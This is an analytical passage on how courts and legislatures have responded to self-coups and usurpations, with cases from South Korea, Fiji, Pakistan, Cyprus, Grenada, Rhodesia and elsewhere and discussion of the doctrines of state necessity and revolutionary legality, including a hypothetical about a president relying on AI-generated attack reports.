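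The Constitutional Court heard 16 witnesses and decided the case on 4 April, 111 days after receiving it. In *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, Hong, a Korean judge, describes the time pressure on the justices. Removal required six votes, only eight of the nine seats were filled, and two more justices were due to retire on 18 April.

All eight Constitutional Court justices voted to remove President Yoon. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, they found that there had been no emergency of the kind the constitution requires for martial law and that he had used the army to obstruct the Assembly. Yoon had argued that no court could review a declaration of martial law, that he had meant it only as a warning, and that it had ended too soon to do any harm. The court rejected all three arguments. Accepting the third would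 have allowed a president to attempt a self-coup and stay in office if it failed quickly enough.

The justices also said that the resistance of citizens and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police, meaning their reluctance, had helped make the Assembly's vote possible.

Yoon ceased to be president when the court announced its decision at 11:22 a.m. His office lowered its flag 20 minutes later, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. By then he was on trial for insurrection, an acting president commanded the army, and nobody with weapons was prepared to fight for him.

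### Fiji in April 2009

Commodore Frank Bainimarama, the head of Fiji's armed forces, overthrew Prime Minister Laisenia Qarase on 5 December 2006. He took over the president's powers and dissolved Parliament. A month later he gave those powers back to the president, Ratu Josefa Iloilo, who approved his actions and appointed him prime minister. Iloilo also granted immunity to everyone involved in the coup.

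Qarase challenged all this in court and initially lost. The High Court held in October 2008 that the president had an unwritten power to act for the public good in a crisis. Pepper (2009), in *Back to the Future*, points out that the regime had appointed the judges to their acting positions after the coup. She was one of Qarase's lawyers, so she isn't a neutral observer.

Three different judges heard the appeal, *Qarase v Bainimarama* (2009), in the Court of Appeal of Fiji over three days in April and ruled for Qarase the next day, 9 April. They held that the president had no unwritten power to rely on. The constitution let a president dismiss a prime minister only if he had lost the confidence of the House of Representatives, and Qarase had not. Its rules for emergencies left it to Parliament to grant emergency powers. The judges asked why a national emergency would require dismissing the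 government that was supposed to deal with it.

The judges were much more cautious about what should happen next. Qarase had promised that if the court restored him, he would call an election and resign. They declined to restore him because they thought that, after more than two years, his dismissal was "simply incapable of being disregarded, reversed or undone". Instead, they declared the takeover unlawful and advised the president to appoint an independent caretaker who would call elections. During the hearing they had asked the government's lawyer for the earliest possible election date, but he could not get an answer from his clients.

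Pepper thinks the court should have declared Qarase's government the lawful one. She also cites the constitutional scholar Anne Twomey's warning that a future president could dismiss a prime minister illegally, knowing that he could then choose the caretaker. But it's hard to see why Bainimarama would have been any more willing to accept a bolder judgment.

The government asked the judges to suspend the ruling while it appealed to the Supreme Court. The judges let it appeal but refused the suspension, and Justice Francis Douglas told the government that it had to leave, according to Fijivillage's *Court rules Qarase's dismissal unlawful*. Bainimarama then said he was giving up his post as prime minister, Business Standard reported in *Fiji Prez fires judges, assumes power*. There was some reason to believe him, because in 2001 an interim government had accepted a ruling by the same court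 against an earlier attempt to abolish the constitution, and had held elections.

At 11.30 the next morning, Iloilo announced on the radio that he had abolished the constitution, made himself head of state and dismissed every judge. He said the security forces supported him (RNZ, *Fiji's President abrogates Constitution and revokes judicial appointments* (2009)). On 11 April, less than 48 hours after the ruling, he reappointed Bainimarama. The capital stayed calm, and The Washington Times (2009) reported that police checkpoints were the only visible sign of a crisis.

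The new rulers moved quickly to stop the judgment from having further effect. A letter to Iloilo from Human Rights Watch (2009) describes how information ministry officials sat in newsrooms and checked stories before publication. The main newspaper appeared with blank spaces where stories should have been. Police and soldiers watched the dismissed judges and kept them out of the court buildings. Police detained the president of the Law Society overnight after he and a High Court judge tried to go to work as usual on 14 April. On 16 April a decree ended all pending cases against the government.

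By the time Fiji's judges came to the case, Bainimarama had run the government for more than two years, and he had commanded the army throughout. He had tolerated the courts while they ruled in his favour and had sent lawyers to argue before them, so the judges could reasonably hope that he would prefer to avoid a confrontation. But their judgment meant that he had to either give up power or stop pretending to govern legally, and he apparently decided overnight.

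Fiji voted again in 2014, under a constitution the regime had imposed in 2013. In August 2025 Fiji's Supreme Court recognised that constitution as legally effective, though it accepted that abolishing the old one had been unlawful. It also left the immunities for the coup's participants in place, according to International IDEA's *Supreme Court of Fiji’s Advisory Opinion on the amendment provisions* (2025).

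### Whether the rulings moved the forces

| Case | Ruling or vote | Time after the seizure began | What the armed forces did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, April 1992 | Members of the closed Congress swore in a rival president | 16 days | Supported Fujimori from the first night | Fujimori stayed in power |
| Guatemala, May 1993 | Constitutional Court voided Serrano's measures | Same day | Went along at first, then announced his departure six days later | Congress elected a new president |
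| Russia, September 1993 | Constitutional Court ruled against Yeltsin, and parliament voted to remove him | Within about a day | Stayed out for nearly two weeks, then shelled parliament | Yeltsin suspended the court and ruled by decree |
| Fiji, April 2009 | Court of Appeal held the 2006 takeover unlawful | More than two years | Already controlled the government and backed the president's response | President abolished the constitution and dismissed the judges |
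| Peru, December 2022 | Congress removed Castillo, 101 to 6 | About two hours | Refused to support him | Police arrested Castillo, and his vice president took over |
| South Korea, December 2024 | National Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law | About two and a half hours | Entered the building but did not clear the chamber, and left after the vote | Yoon lifted martial law, and the Constitutional Court removed him four months later |

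In all six cases, the side that the armed forces supported, or at least did not fight, won. This is consistent with Pion-Berlin and colleagues' finding that military support separates successful self-coups from failed ones. The cases don't show whether the court or legislature influenced the forces' choice. Judges may have persuaded officers who would otherwise have supported the usurper, or the officers may have decided for other reasons.

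The order of events gives a little evidence about whether a ruling influenced the armed forces, because if it did, they should have behaved differently afterwards. In Peru in 1992 and in Fiji they did not, because the army had committed itself before any judge or legislator could act against the takeover. The Russian army did change its behaviour, but it turned against the side that the court had supported.

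The effect of the court's ruling in Guatemala is harder to judge. The army switched sides six days later, but protests and the loss of American aid in that time could explain the change. The ruling probably influenced how the officers acted more than whether they acted. The army could have seized power itself, as it had done twice in the previous eleven years. In 1993 the defence minister instead presented President Serrano's departure as compliance with a court decision, and Congress chose a civilian as the next president.

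In Peru in 2022, the security forces issued their statement so close to the vote in Congress that the timing can't show whether one prompted the other. But the officers cited an article of the constitution and didn't need a court to interpret it. This fits Weingast's theory, because the rule about dissolving Congress was clear enough for everyone to see that President Castillo had broken it.

South Korea offers the best evidence that a formal decision affected soldiers. Before the legislature voted to end martial law, an officer could tell himself that the president had declared it under a constitutional power. After the vote, he knew that the president had a legal duty to lift it. The soldiers left within a couple of hours, while Yoon was still refusing to lift it and allegedly telling a commander to carry on. But they may have left because their task had been to prevent the vote and they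 had failed. Many had also been deliberately slow to follow orders since before midnight.

The evidence as a whole fits the claim that a prompt ruling or vote can help while officers are still undecided but can't do much against an army that has already committed itself. This claim is hard to test because historians usually know that officers were undecided only because some of them later held back. If "undecided" just means that the army ended up abandoning the usurper, the claim is true by definition. Testing it would require evidence from before the ruling or vote, such as intercepted calls or the officers' private messages.

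This dispute has limited bearing on automated force. Cho may have stopped his reinforcements because he respected the constitution or because he feared prison, but a machine that obeys only the president would not have stopped for either reason.

### What six cases cannot show

The most serious problem is that judges and legislators choose when to act. If they sense that the army is wavering, they will be bolder, and their rulings will then appear to work even if they have no effect.

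An invented example shows how large this illusion could be. Suppose there are 100 attempted seizures. In 40 of them the army is wavering and will abandon the usurper whatever the judges do, and in the other 60 it will support him whatever they do. Judges rule against the usurper in 80% of the cases where the army is wavering but in only 20% of the rest. The share of attempts that fail is then

(0.8 × 40) / (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60) = 32 / 44 ≈ 73% where judges rule against the usurper

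(0.2 × 40) / (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 60) = 8 / 56 ≈ 14% where they do not

No ruling changed anything in this example, yet someone who compared these figures would conclude that rulings make a seizure about five times as likely to fail. Rulings can also look less useful than they are if judges rule against a seizure mainly when it is already likely to succeed.

These six cases are also famous partly because they were dramatic. Historians would find little trace of a court that quietly persuaded a president to drop his plans, or of one that said nothing while an army took over. Yeltsin's retreat in March 1993 was one of the quieter cases, and people remember it mainly because of what he did that September.

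The six cases are also not independent of one another. Serrano acted thirteen months after Fujimori and seems to have copied him. The officers who refused to follow Castillo knew that Peruvian courts had since jailed Fujimori and his army chief. South Korean officers knew that their country's courts had convicted two former presidents over a 1979 coup they took part in as generals. Those trials, held long after the earlier seizures, may therefore explain the officers' reluctance as much as anything a court or legislature did on the day.

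## The doctrine of state necessity

The doctrine of state necessity lets a court treat an unconstitutional act as valid because it was needed to preserve the state or its legal order. Judges in some countries have used this and other doctrines to uphold coups, and their rulings have stood. In Fiji, however, appeal judges refused in 2009 to excuse a coup on similar grounds, rejecting a defense based on unwritten crisis powers.

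### An old maxim and a newer doctrine

A court that applies the doctrine admits that the act broke the constitution. Peftinas (2025) writes in *Unconstitutional Legality* that the act counts as lawful only while the necessity lasts, and that the constitution then applies in full again. Unlike an emergency power, the doctrine has no limits that legislators set in advance.

Judges usually present the doctrine as ancient, citing the Latin maxim *salus populi suprema lex esto*, "let the safety of the people be the supreme law", and English writers going back to the thirteenth century. Kirkby argues in *Inventing Necessity* that Commonwealth judges invented the doctrine in the twentieth century and supplied its older history themselves. Until then, according to Lansberg's *Doctrines of Convenience* (2013), necessity was mainly a defence for individuals who had broken the law. Greece's Supreme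 Court used the maxim in 1917 to uphold wartime decrees that the constitution did not allow, but the modern line of Commonwealth cases begins in Pakistan.

### Pakistan in 1955

Pakistan became independent in 1947 without a constitution of its own. A Constituent Assembly was supposed to write one, and in the meantime it served as the legislature. The head of state was a governor-general who formally represented the British Crown. By the autumn of 1954, the Assembly had approved plans for a constitution that would leave the head of state little power, and it had stopped the governor-general from dismissing the cabinet. On 24 October, Governor-General Ghulam Muhammad dissolved the Assembly, claiming that it no longer represented the people.

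The Assembly's president, Tamizuddin Khan, sued and won in the Chief Court of Sind. On appeal, the Federal Court, then the country's highest, ruled that the Assembly's constitutional laws had needed the governor-general's assent. The Assembly had considered itself sovereign and had not asked for his assent in seven years. One of these laws had given the Sind court its power to hear Khan's case, so Khan lost. The ruling also invalidated more than forty other constitutional laws, which removed the legal basis for provincial legislatures and hundreds of statutes.

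Ghulam Muhammad tried to restore 35 of the laws by decree, but the Federal Court held that only a constituent assembly could make constitutional law. He then formally asked the judges for advice. In Special Reference No. 1 of 1955, a majority led by Chief Justice Muhammad Munir advised that necessity allowed him to validate the laws until a new assembly decided what to do with them.

Munir quoted Oliver Cromwell's warning that if people did only what the law allowed, "the throat of the nation might be cut". Stavsky (1983) points out in *The Doctrine of State Necessity in Pakistan* that Cromwell also warned against "feigned necessities".

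In Stavsky's reading, the judges allowed only the head of state to act, and only while the legislature was unable to. He could do only what was immediately necessary to preserve the state, and he had to call a new assembly as soon as practicable. Justice Alvin Cornelius dissented from even this limited power. He thought an emergency might justify commandeering private cars, but not tampering with the constitution.

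The governor-general kept to the terms. Pakistan elected a new assembly in June 1955, and it adopted the country's first constitution in February 1956. But both he and the judges had helped cause the crisis. He had dissolved the only body that could have validated the laws, and the judges had ruled that the laws needed his assent. Edward McWhinney, a constitutional scholar whom Stavsky cites, thought the court could have avoided the problem by declining to decide Khan's case.

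### Cyprus in 1964

Cyprus became independent in 1960 under a constitution that divided power between Greek Cypriots, about 77% of the population, and Turkish Cypriots, about 18%. The vice-president had to be a Turkish Cypriot, and each of the two highest courts had a president who belonged to neither community. After fighting broke out between the communities, the vice-president and the Turkish Cypriot legislators stopped taking part in the government. The court presidents left too, and nobody could replace them without the vice-president. By July 1964 the constitutional court had not heard a case for 14 months, and more than 400 cases were waiting.

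The remaining legislators passed a law that gave the work of both courts to a new Supreme Court. The new judges soon had to decide whether their own court was lawful. In *Attorney-General v Mustafa Ibrahim*, prosecutors appealed against bail for Turkish Cypriots accused of using armed force against the government. The accused argued that the court had no power to hear the appeal because the law creating the court violated the constitution.

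The judges agreed that there was a violation but upheld the law. They required an "imperative and inevitable necessity or exceptional circumstances" and the absence of any other remedy. The measure also had to be proportionate to the need and last no longer than the exceptional circumstances.

This was very different from a coup, because the president and the legislators had won office under the constitution and were replacing courts that could no longer sit. The new court did the same work as the old ones and made nobody harder to remove from power. By contrast, a general who closes a working parliament and then offers to make laws because someone must has created that need himself.

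Still, Stavsky thinks the Cypriot judges were too easily satisfied. None of them asked whether anyone had made a reasonable effort to persuade the vice-president to cooperate, or discussed the Turkish Cypriot legislators' absence when parliament passed the law. Turkish Cypriot leaders have long said that the Greek Cypriots forced them out. If they are right, the government was pleading a necessity it had helped create.

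The requirement that measures be temporary has also limited the use of necessity less than the judges of 1964 probably expected. In 1986 the Supreme Court refused to let parliament use necessity to lower the voting age to 18, because it saw no pressing need. In the 1990s the court began to accept constitutional amendments, reasoning that they would lapse when the emergency ended unless parliament then passed them properly. The emergency has now lasted more than sixty years. Peftinas nonetheless considers the doctrine a success in Cyprus, because it kept the state working and did not change the basic articles of the constitution.

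### Two generals in Pakistan

On 5 July 1977, after months of violent protest over an election that the opposition said was rigged, General Zia-ul-Haq overthrew Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. Zia arrested Bhutto, suspended parts of the constitution and promised elections within 90 days. Bhutto's wife, Nusrat, asked the Supreme Court to free him. By the time the court decided *Begum Nusrat Bhutto v Chief of Army Staff* in November, Zia had postponed the elections and replaced the chief justice.

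Pakistan's Supreme Court held that the 1973 constitution was still the supreme law and that Zia had only departed from it temporarily, to restore order and hold elections. In the meantime he could do anything the constitution allowed a lawful government to do, and anything that served the good of the people or the orderly running of the state. He could even amend the constitution. The court kept the power to review whether particular acts were necessary. It expected elections soon but did not set a date.

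Hardly any of the limits from 1955 survived. Zia was not the head of state, and Peftinas notes that other institutions were working and had a constitutional duty to deal with the unrest. The army had also removed the government that it then had to replace.

Zia had Bhutto hanged in 1979, after the Supreme Court upheld Bhutto's murder conviction. In 1981 Zia barred the courts from reviewing martial law, which ended the supervision the judges had reserved for themselves. He held no parliamentary election until 1985, and he excluded political parties from it. His rule, which the court had treated as a brief interruption, lasted until he died in a plane crash in 1988.

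When Pakistan's Supreme Court next upheld a coup, it set a deadline for elections. General Pervez Musharraf, the army chief, overthrew Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif on 12 October 1999. Three months later he required judges to swear an oath to serve under his orders, and the chief justice and several colleagues lost their posts because they refused. In May 2000 the remaining judges upheld the coup in *Zafar Ali Shah v Pervez Musharraf*. They gave Musharraf three years from the date of the coup to carry out his programme and hold elections. They let him amend the constitution but not its "salient features", such as an independent judiciary and parliamentary government.

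Musharraf held a parliamentary election on 10 October 2002, two days before his deadline. But he had already used a referendum to extend his presidency by five years, and had amended the constitution by decree to let the president dissolve parliament. In 2005 the Supreme Court upheld an amendment that kept this power, along with a law that let him remain army chief. Peftinas reports that the judges now thought the salient features could "evolve". Musharraf remained president until 2008.

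The court's election deadline did some good, since Pakistan got an elected parliament in 2002, whereas under Zia it had waited eight years. But the court set no date for Musharraf to leave, so he could hold the election and stay in power. In 2012 the Supreme Court called the doctrine "malignant" and declared it buried.

### Lord Pearce and the Grenada test

A court can also uphold some of what a usurper does without approving of his rule. In 1965 the white minority government of Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence to avoid majority rule. It kept Daniel Madzimbamuto, a political activist, in detention under its own emergency laws, and his wife, Stella, challenged the detention. In 1968 the Privy Council in London, the colony's final court of appeal, held, with Lord Pearce dissenting, that the rebel government's laws had no legal force.

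He thought that courts should recognise the acts of people who control a country without lawful authority, but only if the acts met three conditions. They had to be reasonably required for the ordinary, orderly running of the state, they could not impair citizens' rights under the lawful constitution, and they could not directly help the usurpation or be intended to help it.

This approach rests on a theory of "implied mandate", which goes back to the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius. A lawful ruler who has lost control of a territory presumably still wants its people to live ordinary lives, so he can be taken to permit whatever that requires. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly after the Civil War. In *Texas v. White* (1869), it held that the rebel states' laws on matters such as marriage and property were generally valid, but that acts in support of the rebellion were void.

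In the mid-1980s, the courts of Grenada drew on both the Cypriot conditions and Lord Pearce's. The Marxist politician Maurice Bishop had taken power in a coup in 1979 and replaced the island's courts with his own. In 1983 a rival faction of his government killed him, and American and Caribbean forces invaded. Prosecutors then charged Andy Mitchell and others with the killing in the court Bishop had created, and the accused argued that this court was unconstitutional.

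The Court of Appeal agreed, but in *Mitchell v DPP* it let the trial court continue for the time being out of necessity. The court's president, Justice Haynes, set out five conditions:

1. Exceptional circumstances that the constitution does not provide for must make immediate action imperative, to protect some vital function of the state.
2. No other reasonable course of action may be available.
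3. The action must be reasonably necessary for peace, order and good government, and go no further than that.
4. It must not impair the just rights of citizens under the constitution.
5. Its sole effect and intention must not be to consolidate or strengthen the revolution.

The last condition is weaker than Lord Pearce's equivalent because of the word "sole". A usurper who bans public meetings can nearly always say that he is also preventing riots. Under Lord Pearce's version, the ban would fail if it directly helped him stay in power, whatever else it did.

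Haynes also had an easier case than the judges in Pakistan, because an elected government had replaced the revolutionary one and upholding the trial court did not help a usurper. (In a separate part of his judgment, he considered when a revolution creates a lawful new order, and refused to recognise Bishop's as one.) Even so, the temporary court lasted until 1991.

### Bangladesh and Nepal

Protesters drove Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina out of Bangladesh on 5 August 2024, and the president dissolved parliament the next day. The constitution no longer provided for a caretaker government, so the president asked the Supreme Court for advice. The judges replied that he could appoint an interim government to fill the constitutional vacuum, and Muhammad Yunus, an economist and Nobel laureate, took office as its head on 8 August. In substance, the judges argued from necessity, and they did so in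 an advisory opinion, as judges in Pakistan had in 1955.

In Nepal, protests brought down Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli in September 2025. The president appointed Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, to lead the country until an election, although the constitution requires the prime minister to be a member of the House of Representatives. He relied on his general duty to protect the constitution. Her appointment, too, is hard to justify except by necessity, but the president made that judgment without waiting for a court.

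Both cases are closer to Cyprus than to Zia's coup, since neither Yunus nor Karki had commanded troops or overthrown the government they replaced. Dissolving parliament is harder to defend than appointing someone to govern, because it removes the body that could have filled the gap lawfully.

### Is the doctrine worth having?

The best argument for the doctrine is that people need to know which laws apply to them. If every act of an unlawful government is void, so are the marriages its officials registered and the sentences its courts passed on burglars. The same problem can arise under a lawful government. In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada found that nearly all of Manitoba's statutes since 1890 were invalid, because the province had enacted them only in English when the constitution required French as well. The judges treated the statutes as valid for as long as it took to translate them,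 citing the Pakistani and Cypriot cases.

Supporters can also argue that necessity gives judges some control over a government they cannot remove. After an attempted coup in Fiji in 2000, the High Court used the doctrine to uphold emergency measures but refused to let the army abolish the constitution. The court said the doctrine was "only valid to protect, not to destroy". A court that simply calls the new rulers criminals loses the chance to make such distinctions.

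Stavsky doubts that this kind of control works. His main example is *Lakanmi* (1970), in which Nigeria's Supreme Court accepted the military government as an interim government of necessity. The court then struck down decrees that targeted named people's assets and barred the courts from interfering, ruling that necessity did not require them. Two weeks later the government issued another decree, which annulled the judgment and declared that the army's takeover had been a revolution, so the court had given the government legal standing without securing a lasting limit on its power.

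He also objects to using necessity to transfer powers from one branch to another. He accepts that an emergency may justify temporary limits on individual rights, but he thinks an executive should take over lawmaking only if the legislature is physically unable to meet in time. A court that approves such a takeover makes it easier for the executive to take over the court's own powers next, as happened in Pakistan in 1981.

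Mahmud (1994), in *Jurisprudence of Successful Treason*, surveyed thirteen cases from eleven post-colonial jurisdictions and found that the courts had validated every usurper then in power except one. Not all the courts relied on necessity. The record suggests that judges rarely use their freedom to refuse, perhaps because those who would refuse have already lost their posts.

Mahmud rejects the use of necessity to justify coups. When President Iskander Mirza carried out Pakistan's 1958 coup, he said he was saving the country from disintegration, but Mahmud thinks his real aim was to avoid an election due the following February. A leader who wants to stay in power can exaggerate or provoke a crisis and then benefit from the doctrine, unless judges ask how the crisis began. None of Haynes's five conditions clearly requires them to ask this.

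Mahmud proposes that judges declare the validity of a successful coup a political question outside their competence. This would let them avoid endorsing the usurper or provoking him into closing the courts. The approach is attractive when the question is who rules, but it does little for a prisoner whose detention depends on whether the new government's laws are valid, because he stays in prison if the judge declines to answer.

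Lord Pearce's version seems the most defensible, because it lets courts protect ordinary people's affairs without declaring that the usurper is entitled to govern. This matters when soldiers and officials are still deciding whom to obey, because a ruling in the usurper's favour can persuade them that resistance is pointless. The weakness of Lord Pearce's version is that the ordinary running of the state also sustains the usurper. The same tax may pay for hospitals and for the soldiers outside parliament, and a court that upholds the tax cannot control how the usurper spends it.

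### A cyberattack that only the leader's AI can detect

Suppose a president announces a foreign cyberattack on the country's power grid and parliament's computers. He suspends parliament until the danger has passed and rules by decree. The only evidence of the attack is a report from AI systems that his office controls, and he says that showing anyone else the data would help the attackers. The opposition asks the supreme court to declare the suspension void.

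A president carrying out a self-coup starts from a fairly strong position. As Lansberg points out, necessity is easiest to plead when the person already holds office lawfully and has only exceeded their powers. He can say he is defending the constitution under which the voters elected him.

The judges must first decide whether the emergency exists. In earlier cases people could at least see part of the crisis for themselves, such as the vacant seats in Cyprus or the riots in Pakistan. Here the judges have only the president's report, and how much it tells them depends on how often his systems would report an attack that wasn't happening. Suppose the judges initially think there is a 10% chance of a real attack, and that the systems would report a real one 95% of the time. If the president can also make them report a false one, and would do so 90% of the time, the chance that the attack is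 real after the report is

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 10.5%

so the judges have learned almost nothing. If an independent system with a 5% false alarm rate had made the same report, the chance would be about 68%. The accuracy of the president's AI at detecting real attacks barely matters as long as he controls what it reports.

The court could therefore put the burden of proof on the president, as Rhodesia's High Court did in 1966 when it required the government to show that its measures were necessary. He could meet that burden by letting security-cleared experts examine the systems and the original network records. If he refused, he would lose, so the court would risk ruling against a president who faced a real attack and had good reason for secrecy.

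The judges may not need to settle this, because the suspension fails the second condition even if the report is entirely true. A cyberattack might justify switching off parliament's computers, but it wouldn't stop 300 legislators from meeting in another building, voting by raising their hands and keeping a record on paper. South Korea's legislators managed to vote with soldiers inside the parliament building.

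The suspension also fails the requirements of proportionality and limited duration. It ends only when the president's systems determine that the danger has passed, so he could extend it indefinitely without issuing another decree.

The wording of the fifth condition matters here. Suspending parliament removes the body that could impeach the president, which is strong evidence that he wants to entrench himself. But he can say that he is also protecting the power grid, so consolidating his rule is not his *sole* purpose. This excuse would not help him under Lord Pearce's test, because the suspension directly strengthens his hold on power.

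The court could then uphold the decree's orders to block hostile network traffic and repair power stations, at least for a few weeks, but strike down its suspension of parliament. Engineers would have legal authority to keep the electricity on, and officers ordered to lock legislators out would know that the court had rejected the president's excuse.

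## Revolutionary legality and the recognition of successful coups

A court that excuses a coup as necessary still treats the old constitution as the law. Some courts have gone further and held that a successful coup destroys the constitution and creates a valid new one. This doctrine, called revolutionary legality, suits a usurper better than the doctrine of necessity, because his powers do not expire and he does not have to show that they were necessary.

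### Kelsen's basic norm

The idea comes from Hans Kelsen (1881–1973), an Austrian legal philosopher who helped draft his country's 1920 constitution. He wanted to explain what makes a rule legally valid without relying on morality or politics. A robber and a tax inspector may both demand money and threaten anyone who refuses. Kelsen argued that the inspector's demand differs because a legal rule authorises it, and some higher rule authorises that rule.

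Suppose a traffic warden fines a driver. The fine is valid because a by-law allows it, the by-law is valid because a statute lets the council make by-laws, and the statute is valid because parliament passed it as the constitution requires. People may have adopted that constitution under the rules of an earlier one, but eventually the chain reaches a first constitution that no earlier law authorised. Kelsen thought lawyers presuppose that people ought to obey this first constitution, and he called that presupposition the basic norm, or *Grundnorm*. Nobody enacted it or can prove it, but anyone who treats the traffic fine as legally binding takes it for granted.

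Lawyers don't presuppose that every constitution somebody writes ought to be obeyed. A professor could draft a new one for France, but it would not be French law, because nobody would obey it. Kelsen therefore made efficacy, meaning that people by and large obey a legal order, a condition of that order's validity. A speed limit stays valid even if drivers break it every day, but if people stop obeying the legal order as a whole, it is no longer law. Efficacy is not enough to make an order valid, because the fact that people obey a rule can't by itself show that they ought to.

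Kelsen used "revolution" for any change to a constitution that its own rules do not allow, whether a crowd, a few officers or the government itself makes it. Peftinas quotes his example of a group that tries to replace a monarchy with a republic. If people start to behave as the new order demands, the new order is valid, and lawyers judge everyone's conduct by it. If the attempt fails, its leaders have committed treason under the old order.

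According to Kelsen, only the content of old laws survives a revolution. Most of them, such as the laws against murder and theft, seem to continue, but they are now valid because the new constitution expressly or tacitly adopts them. The new rulers can therefore choose not to adopt an existing bill of rights.

### Pakistan in 1958 and Uganda in 1966

On 7 October 1958, President Iskander Mirza abolished Pakistan's constitution and put the army chief, General Ayub Khan, in charge of martial law. The Supreme Court was then considering *State v Dosso*, a group of criminal appeals about a colonial regulation for tribal areas. Lower courts had ruled that the regulation violated rights in the 1956 constitution. The judges now had to decide whether those rights still existed.

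Chief Justice Muhammad Munir, who had led the majority in the 1955 necessity case, held that they did not. Citing Kelsen, he reasoned that the coup had become a source of law by succeeding. In his view, the rights had disappeared with the old constitution, and nothing limited the new government's power to make laws. According to Mahmud, the court ruled only twenty days after the coup and cited no evidence that people were obeying the new order. Ayub Khan forced Mirza out within about a day of the ruling.

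Uganda's High Court followed *Dosso* in 1966. Legislators had called for an investigation into corruption charges against Prime Minister Milton Obote, two ministers and Colonel Idi Amin. In February, Obote took full power with the army's support and suspended the National Assembly. The Assembly reconvened in April and hastily approved a new constitution with an executive president, and Obote took that post.

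In *Ex parte Matovu*, Michael Matovu, a county chief in the kingdom of Buganda, challenged his detention under Uganda's new constitution. Milton Obote's government argued that making a constitution was a political act that judges could not examine. The judges rejected this argument, examined the constitution and declared it valid. They relied largely on uncontradicted sworn statements by government officials and on recognition by foreign governments. Idi Amin overthrew Obote in 1971.

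Both courts drew more from Kelsen's theory than it supports. Kelsen described what lawyers presuppose once a new order is working, but he did not say that a judge ought to support whoever appears to be winning. A judge who declares a new order effective within weeks of a coup also helps make it effective, since undecided officials may follow the court.

### Rhodesia's judges and the Privy Council

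In Rhodesia the judges had to rule while the outcome was still in doubt. The white minority government that declared independence in 1965 controlled the civil service and the armed forces, but Britain still claimed authority over the colony and was using economic sanctions to end the rebellion.

Two High Court judges held in 1966 that the government was unlawful but let its emergency measures stand, one on grounds of necessity and the other of public policy. One of them, Justice Goldin, said the claim that the revolution had succeeded rested on "confidence and not reality". He also thought it unrealistic to expect a court to restore constitutional government by refusing to enforce the regime's measures.

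Rhodesia's five appeal judges split three ways in January 1968 over the government's legal status. Chief Justice Hugh Beadle and one colleague held that the government was in control in fact and could do whatever a lawful government could have done under the 1961 constitution. Two others thought it was already lawful inside Rhodesia. Justice John Fieldsend rejected both views, arguing that his court owed its existence to the 1961 constitution and could not decide that this constitution had disappeared.

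Beadle distinguished a government that merely *seems* likely to stay in control from one that *is* likely to. He treated only the second kind as fully lawful, so a government's legal status depended on how confidently a judge could predict that it would last.

Stella Madzimbamuto, whose husband was in detention, appealed to the Privy Council in London, which decided *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke* (1969) in July 1968. Lord Reid, for the majority, accepted that many lawful governments had begun with a coup, and he saw no reason to disagree with the results of the court cases in Pakistan and Uganda. But he held that a usurper cannot be the lawful ruler while the legitimate government is still trying to regain control. Otherwise, the legitimate government would be opposing the lawful ruler by asserting its own rights.

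Rhodesian ministers had already sworn that they would not carry out an adverse ruling from London. Later in 1968, in *R v Ndhlovu*, Beadle's court declared that the Privy Council's decision did not bind it. Beadle reasoned that the government was now fully lawful because Britain would not succeed in removing it in the foreseeable future. Justices Fieldsend and Young resigned that year.

Beadle's forecast held for about eleven years. Sanctions and a guerrilla war then forced the minority government to give up power, and a British governor ran the country from December 1979 until it became independent as Zimbabwe the following April. Fieldsend became Zimbabwe's first chief justice.

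### Courts that ruled after the soldiers had gone

Judges in Ghana and Pakistan rejected Kelsen's theory in the early 1970s, but only after the soldiers who had taken power had left office.

In 1970, Ghana's civilian government dismissed E. K. Sallah, a manager at a state trading company, relying on a rule that let it end any job "established" by the military government of 1966 to 1969. Sallah's job was older than the coup, but government lawyers, citing Kelsen, argued that the coup had abolished every public office and that the soldiers had then established them all afresh. One judge asked whether he was supposed to look for the new basic norm in the armoured cars at Burma Camp, an army base in Accra, and most of the judges found the argument absurd.

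In Pakistan, General Yahya Khan replaced Ayub Khan in March 1969 and resigned in December 1971, after a war in which Pakistan lost its eastern half. Asma Jilani, later famous as the human rights lawyer Asma Jahangir, challenged her father's detention under martial law. In April 1972, in *Asma Jilani v Government of the Punjab*, the Supreme Court overruled *Dosso* and held that Yahya had been a usurper.

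The judges thought Munir had misread Kelsen, who was describing legal systems, not offering a rule for deciding cases. They also thought a new order became valid only through people's habitual obedience, which takes time to develop. Munir had declared a government effective just before it fell. They also noted that he had helped draft the martial law order whose validity he then judged.

Justice Yaqub Ali acknowledged that a usurper's control of force may silence the courts for a while, but wrote that the usurper should stand trial for treason as soon as he loses that control. The judgment still took some courage, because Zulfikar Ali Bhutto's civilian government was itself ruling by martial law.

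*Asma Jilani* did not prevent the court from upholding General Zia's coup in 1977. In that 1972 decision, the judges had listed the kinds of acts by a usurper that they would condone, including acts that promoted the good of the people. Mahmud argues that this phrase gave the court a way to uphold the coup, since a general can claim this of almost any act.

### Popular acceptance

Judges who wanted to keep Kelsen's test but make it harder to pass began to ask why people were obeying. In the Grenada murder case, *Mitchell v DPP*, Justice Haynes would recognise a revolutionary government only if it met four conditions:

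1. It is firmly established and has no rival.
2. People by and large obey it.
3. They obey because they accept and support it, and not merely from fear or coercion.
4. It does not appear oppressive and undemocratic.

Haynes said judges should not encourage ambitious officers to believe that a few years in power would make their rule lawful. He wanted specific facts, not bare opinion, from which a court could infer that the people supported Maurice Bishop's government, and he found too few. Justice Liverpool concluded in the same case that Bishop's government had become lawful.

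Lesotho's chief justice, B. P. Cullinan, rejected the third condition in *Mokotso* (1988). He agreed that a new government must prove its legality. But he thought a court has to recognise the government once people give in, even unwillingly, though the court should wait longer if they are unwilling. He upheld the military government that had taken power in 1986, noting the celebrations in the streets. Other soldiers overthrew that government within a few years.

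A Lesotho court later objected that Haynes's extra conditions don't fit history. Many states began with a conquest or an uprising that most of their people never approved, and it would be odd to say that they still have no law. This is a good reason to recognise a government whose origins are generations old, but a much weaker reason to recognise one after twenty days.

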